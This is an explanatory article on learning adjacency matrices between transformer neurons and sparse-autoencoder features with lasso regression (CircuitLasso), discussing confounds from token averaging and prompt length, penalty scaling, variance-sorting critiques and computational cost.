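# Learning causal graphs of neurons and features with sparse regression

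## What a learned adjacency matrix is, and why anyone would estimate one

A learned adjacency matrix is a table of numbers in which the entry in row i and column j is the estimated weight of the edge from component i of a neural network to component j. To estimate one, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the values of its components, and regresses each component on those the network computes before it, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The remaining coefficients form a graph. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, and it uses statistical methods from causal discovery, which tries to recover graphs of cause and effect from data. People often interpret the edges as causes, but this is sometimes badly wrong.

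### Activations, features and circuits

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as an attention part, which moves information between tokens, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. Both parts take their input from the residual stream, a running vector for each token, and add their output back to it. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. A contribution from layer 2 can therefore reach layer 9 without passing through the layers between them.

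An activation is the number a component takes on a given input, and a location is a place where someone records activations, such as the output of layer 5. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model and standard test subject, has twelve layers, and each layer's output has 768 activations per token, one per neuron. Single neurons make poor nodes for a graph because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a dictionary that rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few features out of many thousands. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of 32,768 features per layer for GPT-2 small. One feature in layer 12, which the paper labels "-self", had an activation of 1.35 at the word "himself" in "He said that himself was hungry" and fell to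 zero when "him" or "he" replaced that word.

A circuit is the set of components and connections that produces a given behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuit that Pythia-70M, a small language model, uses to pick "is" after "The teacher" and "are" after "The teachers". In circuits built from features, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on tasks of this kind, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. The comparison somewhat favours features, because an SAE never reconstructs its input exactly (theirs missed 1–15% of the variance) and the feature circuits could include the leftover errors as nodes, each of them a whole vector.

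### A chain of three nodes

A directed acyclic graph is a set of nodes joined by arrows, with no route along the arrows that returns to its starting point. A structural equation model attaches an equation to each node, giving its value as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. Suppose three features sit in three successive layers, each driving the next:

x₁ = ε₁
x₂ = 0.8·x₁ + ε₂
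x₃ = 0.5·x₂ + ε₃

These are assignments and run in one direction only, a point that Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, make in their introduction to the subject. The adjacency matrix of the chain has two nonzero entries:

| From / to | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the nodes in order of computation, every edge lies above the diagonal.

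An intervention, usually written in the form do(x₁ = 1), sets a node to a chosen value and overrides the node's own equation. Raising x₁ by one unit while leaving x₂ free to respond raises x₂ by 0.8 and x₃ by 0.4, so the total effect of x₁ on x₃ is 0.4. Raising x₁ while holding x₂ fixed leaves x₃ unchanged, so the direct effect is zero. Adding a shortcut of 0.3 from x₁ to x₃, which the residual stream makes possible, would make the direct effect 0.3 and the total effect 0.7.

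In a linear system the total effects follow from the direct ones: multiply the weights along each path, then add up the paths. Shojaie and Michailidis (2009), in *Penalized Likelihood Methods for Estimation of Sparse High Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs*, write this as a matrix identity,

I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹,

where A holds the direct effects and I is the identity matrix. In the chain without the shortcut, A² has a single nonzero entry, the 0.4 from x₁ to x₃, and all higher powers vanish.

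Regression can recover either the direct or the total effect here, depending on which variables it includes. With plenty of data, regressing x₃ on x₁ and x₂ together gives coefficients of 0 and 0.5, the direct effects. Regressing x₃ on x₁ alone gives 0.4, the total effect of x₁. Someone who hadn't recorded x₂ would therefore draw an arrow from x₁ to x₃, even though x₁ has no direct effect on x₃.

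In nonlinear systems, the direct effect of x₁ may also depend on the value at which x₂ is held. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), the online version of a 2001 paper by Judea Pearl, gives definitions that reduce to path coefficients in linear models but differ from them in nonlinear ones. Transformers are nonlinear, so a single matrix entry can at best represent some average of the direct effect over the recorded prompts.

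### The method

The recent version of the procedure is CircuitLasso, which Yin and colleagues introduced in their 2026 paper. They run a model on a set of prompts, record the activations at chosen locations, average them over the tokens of each prompt, and arrange the components in the order in which the model computes them. For each component j they then look for coefficients such that

x_j ≈ Σ A[i, j]·x_i, summing over the components i at earlier locations,

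while a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients (an L1 penalty) pushes most of them to exactly zero. Statisticians call this kind of regression the lasso. The coefficients for x_j fill column j of the matrix. With SAE features the full problem is too large, so they fit pairs of locations separately, in practice each layer and the next.

The result is a linear surrogate for what the network computes. Yin and colleagues claim only that it gives a "dependency skeleton", a map of which components are related, and warn against treating the weights as exact causal effects.

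### Why not just read the weights?

Estimating a graph can seem a roundabout way to study an open model, since anyone with a copy has every weight and knows the order of computation. Statisticians have to infer the graph of a gene network or an economy because they can't observe its mechanism directly.

The problem with the graph of the weights is that it connects nearly everything to nearly everything. Elhage and colleagues point out that because all layers share the residual stream, one can multiply the output weights of any layer by the input weights of any later one to get "virtual weights" that link the two directly. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) computed these for a one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, and its 2.9 million parameters became roughly 331 million virtual weights.

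The size of a weight also doesn't show whether it matters. In that model, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any next token points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights and attribute them to the model compressing many distinct connections into a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. Deleting the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the prediction error by only about 0.01 nats, but tens of millions of helpful weights remained. This was a toy model without the normalisation steps of a standard transformer, and there is little reason to expect the connections in a deep network to be tidier.

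One can also train a network whose weights are easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) forced most weights to zero during training and obtained circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), an automated pipeline found explanations for up to 20–30% of the high-impact nonzero weights in such models, compared with 0–3% in dense ones. The low rate for dense models is discouraging for anyone who needs to explain one that already exists.

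SAE features add another difficulty because they are not units of the original network. Their dictionaries are trained after the model, so no model parameter directly connects a feature in layer 8 to one in layer 9. The first feature can affect the second through its dictionary's decoder, the layer, and the next dictionary's encoder, but this path includes nonlinear steps and an attention pattern that changes with the prompt. With 32,768 features per layer, two adjacent layers of GPT-2 small have a little over a billion candidate edges.

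The most direct way to test these edges is by intervention. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) describes doing this in two models of cell biology by ablating one feature (here, switching it off) and measuring how all the features in later layers change. One run covers every edge that leaves the ablated feature. Even so, ablating each feature in the first eleven layers of GPT-2 small, on each of the 8,551 sentences in Yin and colleagues' data, would take about 3.1 billion runs. Fewer are needed in practice, because most features are already at zero on any given sentence and switching them off changes nothing, but the number is still very large. Separating direct from total effects over several layers takes further runs with the intermediate features held fixed.

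Regression needs one run of the model per sentence to collect the data, and no further runs after that. The saving in compute is smaller compared with gradient methods, which approximate interventions. Marks and colleagues explain that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every node on a chosen output for a pair of prompts. But a backward pass starts from one target, and a feature graph has thousands of possible targets in each layer. The case for regression is therefore strongest when someone wants a first map of feature-to-feature connections and intends to check the interesting ones by other means.

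### Where the method comes from

The statistical idea is two decades older than its use on language models. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, proposed estimating a graph by regressing each variable on all the others and connecting it to those with nonzero coefficients. The edges have no direction. For normally distributed variables, an edge means that the two variables it connects are still dependent given all the others.

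Regressing each variable on all the others links two independent causes of a common outcome, because among cases with the same outcome, a high value of one cause makes a high value of the other less likely. Shojaie and Michailidis showed in 2009 that finding the graph is much easier if the order of the variables is known in advance. One regresses each variable only on its predecessors, the order determines the direction of the arrows, and the problem splits into a separate lasso regression for each variable. Without a known order, finding the graph is computationally hard in general, and some graphs fit the same data equally well with their arrows reversed. Shojaie and Michailidis had gene regulation and measurements over time in mind, where researchers often have to guess the order or run extra experiments to find it, but in a neural network the order is already known.

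Narendra and colleagues applied regressions of this kind to neural networks in 2018. They worked with image classifiers, reduced the response of each filter (a pattern detector) to a single number, and predicted it from the filters of the preceding layer. Regressions on SAE features followed in December 2023, when Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman, in *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs*, fitted a sparse linear map from the features before an MLP in Pythia-70M to the features after it. The map predicted one output feature as 0.26 times a "former" feature plus 0.23 times an "old" feature plus 0.10 times a "young" feature. They noted that "this work is correlational".

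Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, mapped statistical relations between features in adjacent layers and found that a considerable number pass through from one layer to the next. CircuitLasso (2026) combined the known order, the lasso and SAE features in one procedure. Its claims differ slightly between versions. The abstract of the CircuitLasso paper, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, as listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, presents circuit learning as a way to model "causal relationships" between components, while the full paper disclaims the assumptions needed for a causal interpretation.

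### Wiring, effect and dependence

That wobble in vocabulary is common, and it comes from using one word, "connection", for three different things.

Wiring means the connections fixed by the weights and the architecture, which are the same for every prompt. In the chain, it consists of the weights 0.8 and 0.5 and the absence of a shortcut.

An effect is the change in one component that results from changing another. It is defined for a particular intervention, which specifies how large the change is, which prompts it is made on, and which other components are held fixed. Wiring allows one component to affect another but doesn't guarantee that it will. For example, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is part of the wiring, but its effect on the output is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other contributions to the prediction overwhelm it.

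A regression measures dependence, which is a pattern in recorded data. This pattern changes with the choice of prompts even though the network stays the same. A regression can also find dependence in the opposite direction to the causal arrows. If the noise terms in the chain all have variance 1, regressing x₁ on x₃ gives a coefficient of about 0.28, yet setting x₃ to any value leaves x₁ unchanged. Knowing the order of computation prevents this mistake in a learned adjacency matrix, but it does not prevent a false edge when an earlier and a later feature both respond to the same word in the prompt and neither influences the other.

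Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how much a feature's statistical dependence with the output can differ from its effect on the output. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a dependence-based score ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after the fact, but their aggregate results show the same pattern. Across four pairs of a model and an SAE, they ablated single features and compared the change in the output with two predictions. Among ablations that had any effect, a linear probe (a regression of the output on the feature's recorded activation) predicted the direction of the change correctly in 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97%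 for predictions from the model's gradients.

They also prove that more data of the same kind does not necessarily help. Recorded prompts show how a model responds only along the directions in which its activations vary on those prompts. Two models can give the same outputs on every recorded prompt and still respond in opposite ways to an intervention that pushes the activations in a new direction. Without further assumptions, no statistic computed from the recordings alone can determine even the sign of the intervention's effect.

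We can't assume the 17–35% figure holds for CircuitLasso. Guo and colleagues' probe uses one feature at the last token, and it predicts no change from a feature that is active only earlier in the prompt. A lasso fit includes many features at once and averages over tokens, so it may do better or worse. The proof does apply to CircuitLasso, because a lasso coefficient is also a statistic of recorded data.

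## Collecting the activations: nodes, prompts and averages

A lasso coefficient is computed from recorded data, so its meaning depends partly on choices made before the regression. A researcher has to decide which numbers serve as nodes, which prompts to run, and whether one observation is a token or a whole prompt.

### Residual-stream states or component outputs

Yin and colleagues record layer outputs in GPT-2 small. A layer's output is the state of the residual stream at that depth. The layer 8 states of all the tokens together determine the layer 9 states, so information from layer 2 can reach layer 9 only through layer 8. Regressing each layer on the one before it would therefore be enough if the regression used the full states, but SAEs and averaging both discard part of them.

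The main drawback is that features carry over from one layer to the next. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a feature in layer 8 will often predict its counterpart in layer 9 even if layer 9 does nothing with it.

Recording only what each attention or MLP part adds avoids most of this, and an edge then comes closer to meaning that one part used another's output. But the shortcuts through the residual stream now matter, so the regression needs every earlier part as a candidate predictor. GPT-2 small has 24 parts and therefore 276 pairs of locations, compared with 11 pairs of adjacent layers. Yin and colleagues use this approach on InterpBench, a benchmark of 86 transformers with known circuits. Each attention head's output is a vector (64 numbers in GPT-2 small), so a graph with heads as nodes also needs a rule for turning a block of coefficients into one edge.

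In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) recorded activations only at layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium and learned a graph among 64 features there. Features in one layer have no order of computation, so they used a penalty against cycles to help determine the direction of the edges. It is hard to see how such a graph could describe the network's computation, because all 64 features are readings of the same state and none is an input to another. An edge between two of them can only reflect something they share, such as a common source in an earlier layer. Meherab and colleagues list the use of a single layer among their limitations.

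### Neurons or SAE features

Marks and colleagues found that circuits of neurons needed far more nodes than circuits of features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that such comparisons recorded the neurons in the wrong place. An MLP expands its input into a wide hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, and then projects the result back to the width of the residual stream. Earlier work recorded neurons after this projection, which mixes the hidden units.

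Arora and colleagues compared hidden units with MLP outputs in Llama 3.1 8B on the same kind of subject-verb agreement task. Circuits built from hidden units were about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs. They were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits, but a better gradient-based method for scoring nodes removed this difference. With that method, about 200 hidden units recovered almost all of the model's performance.

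They chose nodes by gradients, so their result doesn't show how well a lasso would do with either kind of node. They also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. But hidden units need no extra training and have no reconstruction error. Anyone who publishes a feature graph should probably also fit a graph on hidden units for comparison.

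Another weakness of SAE features as nodes is that they overlap. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has room for at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, far fewer than the features in its dictionaries, so changing the stream along one feature's direction changes the readings of others. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with and without a penalty on overlap, and found that features did not become close to perpendicular without it. The penalty reduced the overlap, and once they had also fine-tuned the model around the SAE, there was no significant loss on school mathematics problems. Published dictionaries mostly lack such a penalty, so a graph may show two features as separate nodes even though changing one also changes the other.

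Later layers of the model also receive the SAE's reconstruction error as input. Arora and colleagues, like Marks and colleagues, allow this error as a node. Yin and colleagues leave it out of their data, so it can produce false edges, as any unrecorded variable can.

### Which prompts

A regression can only find an edge between nodes whose activations vary across the prompts. Natural text elicits many behaviours, most of them rarely, while a task dataset elicits a few behaviours often. Yin and colleagues fitted their GPT-2 graphs on CoLA, a dataset introduced in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018). It contains example sentences from the linguistics literature, labelled as acceptable or unacceptable, including odd ones such as "Myself saw me." A graph fitted to these sentences describes how GPT-2 processes linguists' examples, and some of its edges may be absent on newspaper text.

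On InterpBench, Yin and colleagues pool the ordinary prompts with corrupted ones, the altered inputs that intervention methods use for comparison. This doubles the number of rows and adds variation in whatever the alteration changes. With pairs like "The teacher" and "The teachers", for instance, grammatical number is no longer tied to particular vocabulary. But the corruption becomes a common cause of changes in every feature that responds to grammatical number, so these features switch together whether or not one influences another. Two rows that differ by one word also carry less information than two unrelated prompts, and both should go on the same side of any split between fitting and test data.

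### One average per prompt

Yin and colleagues compute the SAE features at every token and then average them, so that each prompt gives one row. Their values for the "-self" feature in layer 12 show the effect:

| Sentence | Tokens | Activation at the "-self" word | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiss himself. | 5 | 1.5254 | 0.3051 |
| He said that himself was hungry. | 8 | 1.3509 | 0.1689 |
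| This list includes my name on itself. | 9 | 1.5277 | 0.1697 |
| Myself saw me. | 5 | 0.8009 | 0.1602 |

(The token counts seem to include a start marker, since "himself" is the fourth word of the second sentence but the fifth token.)

The feature is active on exactly one token in each sentence. Its activation on that token is 13% higher in the first sentence than in the second, but its average activation is 81% higher. Between the last two sentences, the activation on the active token differs by a factor of almost two, while the average differs by only 6%.

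Averaging also removes information about which token each feature was active on. In "He said that himself was hungry.", another layer 12 feature responds to the full stop with an activation of 6.0688, which averages to 0.7586. The two features are never active on the same token of this sentence, but both are positive in its row. Across a dataset, features that are often active in the same kinds of sentence will correlate even if they respond to unrelated words. GPT-2 passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a full-stop feature in layer 11 cannot influence a "-self" feature on an earlier word in layer 12. However, the order of the layers permits an edge from the first feature to the second, and the averages cannot rule it out.

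Merging positions can also create chains that don't exist. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (2025) gives an example where aspirin at time 0 cures a headache at time 2, and a headache at time 8 causes absence from work at time 10. If all headaches are merged into one variable, aspirin is related to headaches and headaches are related to absence, but aspirin has no effect on absence. The same can happen with a "plural" feature if something drives the feature on one noun and the feature drives something else from a different noun.

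Averaging over tokens also causes a problem when one feature is a nonlinear function of another. Suppose a layer 9 feature equals the amount by which a layer 8 feature exceeds 1, and is 0 otherwise. If the layer 8 feature is 0 on one token and 2 on another, the layer 9 feature averages 0.5. If the layer 8 feature is 1 on both tokens, the layer 9 feature averages 0. The layer 8 average is 1 in both cases, so no function of it can predict the layer 9 average correctly in both.

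Geneticists have the same difficulty with tissue samples, which pool many cells. Luo, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data*, proved that averaging generally preserves the form of a causal relation only if the relation is linear. They also simulated two variables with a common cause and tested whether they were independent given that cause. With nonlinear relations, the test's precision fell from 0.846 on individual samples to 0.402 on averages. With linear relations, it hardly changed (0.943 and 0.932). These figures don't carry over directly to language models, because the tokens of a sentence are not independent draws, as the simulated samples were. But SAE encoders do have thresholds, which are the kind of nonlinearity that causes the problem.

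### Prompt length as a shared influence

Suppose every sentence has n tokens, including one full stop with activation a and one reflexive pronoun with activation b. The averages are a/n and b/n. If a, b and n are all independent of each other, then

Cov(a/n, b/n) = E[a] · E[b] · Var(1/n),

which is positive whenever the lengths vary. If half of the sentences have five tokens and half have eight, and each activation has a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, the correlation between the two averages is 0.56. The features have no connection in the network, and the whole correlation comes from dividing by the same n.

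Averaging is reasonable for a feature that is active at a steady rate per token, but misleading for one that is active once per sentence. Klebanov and Yakovlev (2008), in *A nitty-gritty aspect of correlation and network inference from gene expression data*, studied signals summed over a varying number of cells. In one illustrative calculation, the sums for two independent genes had a correlation above 0.9999. Averages over independent, identical cells have the same correlation as single cells, which is why averaging suits the steady feature. *Ratios* (2007) gives the general condition for the misleading case, using an example of babies and storks per woman. Dividing two quantities by a third can create a spurious correlation if they don't shrink to zero along with it. A full-stop feature meets this condition because its total activation is about the same in a short sentence as in a long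 one.

A simple correction is to include 1/n as an extra, unpenalized predictor in every regression. In the example above, this removes the false edge completely. It may also remove some real signal, since longer sentences also differ in content. Fitting only prompts of equal length is cleaner but uses less data. Meherab and colleagues fitted separate graphs for their three question sets because the lengths differed (22.6 words on average in one, 9.6 in another). Length still varies within each set, and because they also trained a separate SAE for each set, the nodes of one graph don't correspond to those of another.

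### Alternatives to the average

The maximum over tokens would keep the 1.5254 regardless of sentence length, although longer sentences have more chances to produce a high value. The sum counts repeated activations, but for common features it grows with sentence length. The evidence from other uses is mixed, and none of it concerns recovering a graph. *Latent Terms*, a 2026 paper on document search, found that sums of SAE features worked slightly better than maxima, which it attributes to the weaker, repeated activations that a maximum discards. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for environmental topics and the maximum for social and governance ones.

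Meherab and colleagues average the residual stream over tokens and then encode the average. With a ReLU encoder, this can never give a higher value than encoding each token and then averaging, and a feature that is active on one token may vanish. They trained their SAEs on such averages, as *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) also does for spans of text. This is easier to defend than feeding averages to an SAE trained on single tokens.

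Using one row per token preserves the position of each activation. Regressing a token's layer 9 features on only its own layer 8 features misses what attention brings in from earlier tokens, so the predictors should include those tokens' features too. With templated prompts, one can treat the same unit at different positions as different nodes, as Arora and colleagues do. This works if, for example, the third token is always the subject, but in ordinary text the third token has no fixed role. Tokens from the same sentence are also not independent, so 68,000 tokens from 8,551 sentences provide far less information than 68,000 independent observations would.

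### Sample size, rare features and scale

Each regression in the CoLA study has 32,768 candidate predictors and 8,551 sentences, or almost four candidates per observation. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) explains that the largest chance correlation among unrelated variables rises with their number. Here it would be only about 0.05 for normally distributed variables, but it can be much higher for SAE features, which are mostly zero. In the Gemma dictionaries that *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses, between 59 and 141 of about 16,000 features (less than 1%) are active on an average token. If, in the extreme case, each GPT-2 feature were active in just one randomly chosen sentence, about 125,000 pairs of features across two adjacent layers would share their sentence by chance and correlate perfectly.

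Studies differ on which features to keep. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) drops features with an activation density above 0.01 as too generic, whereas Meherab and colleagues keep the most active ones. Dropping common features risks removing a shared cause, while rare features have too little data to be useful as nodes anyway. It therefore seems safer to require that each feature be active on a minimum number of prompts. This also excludes constant columns, which made one of Meherab and colleagues' correlation calculations return invalid values.

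The lasso penalises the size of coefficients, so a feature with large activations incurs a smaller penalty for the same influence, because it needs a smaller coefficient. Yin and colleagues therefore scale every predictor to the same length (the square root of its sum of squares) before fitting, and convert the coefficients back afterwards. They don't mention centring the predictors, and their equation has no intercept. Averaged SAE features are never negative, so without centring, two features that are positive in most sentences can predict each other just because both have a positive mean. Subtracting each feature's mean prevents this.

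### What to record and report

- The exact location of each node: residual-stream state or component output, and for MLP neurons, before or after the final projection.
- The SAE, and the share of variance it misses on these prompts.
- The source and number of prompts, and which of them are corrupted copies of others.
- The length of each prompt in tokens, and whether start markers or padding count towards the average.
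- Every nonzero activation with its token position, so that others can try a different way of pooling.
- The pooling rule, and whether encoding came before or after it.
- The number of prompts on which each feature is active, with any cut-offs.
- The centring and scaling of both predictors and outcomes.
- The edges that disappear when prompt length enters as a predictor, or when tokens replace prompts as rows.

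## Fitting the regressions and choosing the penalty

After recording, centring and scaling the activations, a researcher has a table X with one row per component and one column per prompt. The fitting step looks for the matrix A that minimises

‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁.

The first term adds up the squared prediction errors over all components and prompts. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. At λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, and above some value of λ every coefficient is zero. A must also be block upper triangular, meaning A[i, j] can be nonzero only if component i is at an earlier location than component j. Yin and colleagues set the forbidden entries to zero at the start and never update them. Within a transformer layer, they place attention before the MLP.

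### Separate regressions

Column j of A contains the edges into component j and affects only the prediction of component j. Both terms of the objective are sums over columns, so fitting each column separately minimises the whole objective. In the three-node chain, the column for x₂ has one free coefficient and the column for x₃ has two, and neither regression depends on the result of the other.

Shojaie and Michailidis use this to estimate a graph of p nodes with p − 1 lasso regressions, each with between 1 and p − 1 predictors. The total computing time grows with the number of observations times p², as it does for computing the covariance matrix. The regressions can run in parallel, and a bad fit in one column doesn't affect the others.

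### What the known order replaces

Without an order, the objective is much harder to minimise because the edges must not form a cycle. Ten nodes already allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ acyclic graphs. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced the search through these graphs with a smooth function of the weights,

h(A) = tr(exp(A∘A)) − d,

where A∘A is A with every entry squared, tr is the sum of the diagonal, and d is the number of nodes. The diagonal of the k-th power of A∘A adds up the weights of all routes that return to their starting node in k steps. The exponential adds these powers together, dividing the k-th by k!, so h is zero exactly when the graph has no cycle. For two nodes joined by edges of 0.5 in both directions, h is about 0.063, and deleting either edge makes it 0. Their method, NOTEARS, minimises the lasso objective while forcing h towards zero.

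Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar (2022), in *DAGMA*, used the logarithm of a determinant instead:

h(A) = −log det(sI − A∘A) + d·log s.

With s = 1, this is also a sum over the powers of A∘A, but it divides the k-th power by k instead of k!. For a cycle of ten edges, the divisor is 10 instead of 3.6 million, so long cycles are easier to detect. The paper that introduced this function reports that it is about ten times faster to compute than the earlier ones. The overall problem is still nonconvex in both methods, so an optimiser can stop at a solution that is not the best one.

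When the order is known, fixing certain entries at zero rules out cycles. The problem is then convex, so any minimum an optimiser finds is global.

### The variance critique

NOTEARS did very well on simulated data, but Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) argued in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that much of this success came from the way variance happened to increase from cause to effect in the simulations. Least squares tends to direct an edge from the variable with the smaller variance to the one with the larger. In the chain, with noise of variance 1, x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 1.64. Treating x₁ as the cause of x₂ gives a total squared error of 2 (the variance of x₁ plus the variance of x₂ that x₁ doesn't explain), while the reverse gives 2.25, so least squares picks the right direction. If x₁ is multiplied by 10, as in a change of units, the totals become 101 and 62.6, and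 least squares picks the wrong direction. If both variables have variance 1, the totals are equal.

In typical simulations, each variable adds its own noise to what it receives, so variance builds up along the causal order. Reisach and colleagues define "varsortability" as the fraction of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulated graphs but was 0.57, close to chance, on a real protein signalling dataset. They also tested a deliberately naive method that sorts the variables by increasing variance and regresses each on the ones before it with a lasso. This method matched NOTEARS on raw simulated data, but both did badly when the data were standardised.

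This shortcut fails on the chain. The variance of x₃ is 1.41, so sorting by variance gives the order x₁, x₃, x₂. Regressing in that order produces three edges (0.4 from x₁ to x₃, 0.64 from x₁ to x₂, and 0.4 from x₃ to x₂), but the true graph has only two.

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023) dispute this explanation in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*. They constructed a three-variable example in which variance rises along the whole causal order and least squares still gives the wrong graph. They note that the guarantees for least squares require roughly equal noise variances, and standardising makes the variances unequal. In simulated 50-node graphs with equal noise, standardising the data made the largest noise variance about 2,079 times the smallest. Under either explanation, methods that search for directions by least squares depend on the scale of the data. *Composable Causality*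 (2026), a benchmark for time series, also found this dependence. Its raw data had an average varsortability of 0.93, and standardising had a material effect on six of its nine data variants but none on scale-invariant methods. Standardising doesn't remove every shortcut, however. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) describes a variant that sorts variables by the share of their variance that regression can explain, which doesn't change with scale.

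Yin and colleagues reply that the critique does not apply to CircuitLasso, because the architecture supplies the order and the optimiser does not have to determine the direction of any edge. They are right about direction. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) compares three algorithms, two of which first estimate an order and then select each variable's parents with a lasso. CircuitLasso needs only the second step, but the scale of the data still affects which edges the lasso keeps.

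### How the penalty produces zeros

Suppose the predictors are orthonormal, which means that each has length 1 and no two overlap. Each coefficient a can then be found separately by minimising

(b − a)² + λ|a|,

where b is its least-squares value. For positive b, setting the derivative to zero gives a = b − λ/2, or a = 0 if b is smaller than λ/2. Negative coefficients move towards zero in the same way. This operation is called soft-thresholding.

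Many papers put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, which makes the threshold λ instead of λ/2. With λ = 0.2:

| Least-squares coefficient | Squared error not halved | Squared error halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Yin and colleagues halve the error in their description of the solver but not in their main equation. Others also divide the error by the number of observations. With 8,551 sentences, λ = 0.2 in the unhalved sum is equivalent to about 0.000012 in a halved average. A value of λ therefore means little without the exact formula and the scaling of the data.

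The surviving coefficients are also too small. An edge of 0.7 in the middle column corresponds to a least-squares coefficient of 0.8, and the relative error is larger for weak edges. A common remedy is to use the lasso only to select predictors and then estimate their coefficients by ordinary least squares.

The scale of the outcome also affects which edges a given λ keeps. If the predictors are centred, orthogonal and of length 1, each least-squares coefficient is the correlation between predictor and outcome multiplied by the length of the outcome. With the same λ, an outcome four times as long therefore keeps edges at a quarter of the correlation. In Pythia-70M, the activation vectors after the MLP have a length of 52 in layer 5 and 13 in layer 4, so using one λ for all layers could give layer 5 more incoming edges purely because its activations are larger. Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend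 scaling all variables to a common variance for this reason. Yin and colleagues describe scaling the predictors but not the outcomes.

### FISTA and its cost

When predictors overlap, changing one coefficient changes the best value of the others, and no simple formula gives the answer. Yin and colleagues use FISTA (fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm), which starts from an initial guess and repeats three steps:

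1. Compute the prediction errors and move all the coefficients a small step in the direction that reduces them fastest.
2. Soft-threshold every coefficient, with a threshold proportional to λ and the size of the step.
3. Extrapolate a little further along the direction of the last change, and start the next round from there.

The extrapolation makes the method fast. After k rounds, the gap to the minimum shrinks at least as fast as 1/k², so making the gap 100 times smaller takes about 10 times as many rounds. Without extrapolation, the corresponding guarantee would require 100 times as many. Strongly correlated predictors slow the method by forcing smaller steps. Yin and colleagues stop when the objective falls by less than one part in a million, and they start each fit from the solution for a nearby λ.

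For one pair of adjacent GPT-2 layers, the 1.07 billion coefficients take up 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes each, and FISTA needs several arrays of that size. Splitting the outcomes into batches reduces the memory needed without changing the result. One round over 8,551 sentences requires two large matrix products, or about 18 trillion multiplications. The experiments used an A100 graphics processor. At its peak single-precision speed, one round would take roughly two seconds, so a thousand rounds would take about half an hour.

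They also compare the computation CircuitLasso needs with that of EAP-ig, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of intervening on each edge. They derive conditions under which CircuitLasso is certain to need less computation for graphs of neurons. For the 24 attention and MLP outputs of GPT-2 small, this guarantee requires prompts longer than about 0.32/√ε tokens, where ε is the permitted gap to the minimum. For ε = 0.0001, that is 32 tokens, four times the average length of a CoLA sentence. The formula is a rough guide because it leaves out constant factors. It also doesn't cover SAE features, where replacing 768 neurons with 32,768 features multiplies the computation for the regression by about 1,800.

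On the small transformers of InterpBench, CircuitLasso took an average of 16.3 seconds per case, compared with 49.1 for EAP-ig. A nonlinear version took 3.7 times as long as the linear one, which removed the speed advantage.

### Two designs with the same name

Yin and colleagues use the name CircuitLasso for two different regressions. For neurons, they regress each location on all earlier locations jointly. For SAE features, they regress each location on one earlier location at a time, in practice the previous layer. The coefficients therefore mean different things in the two regressions.

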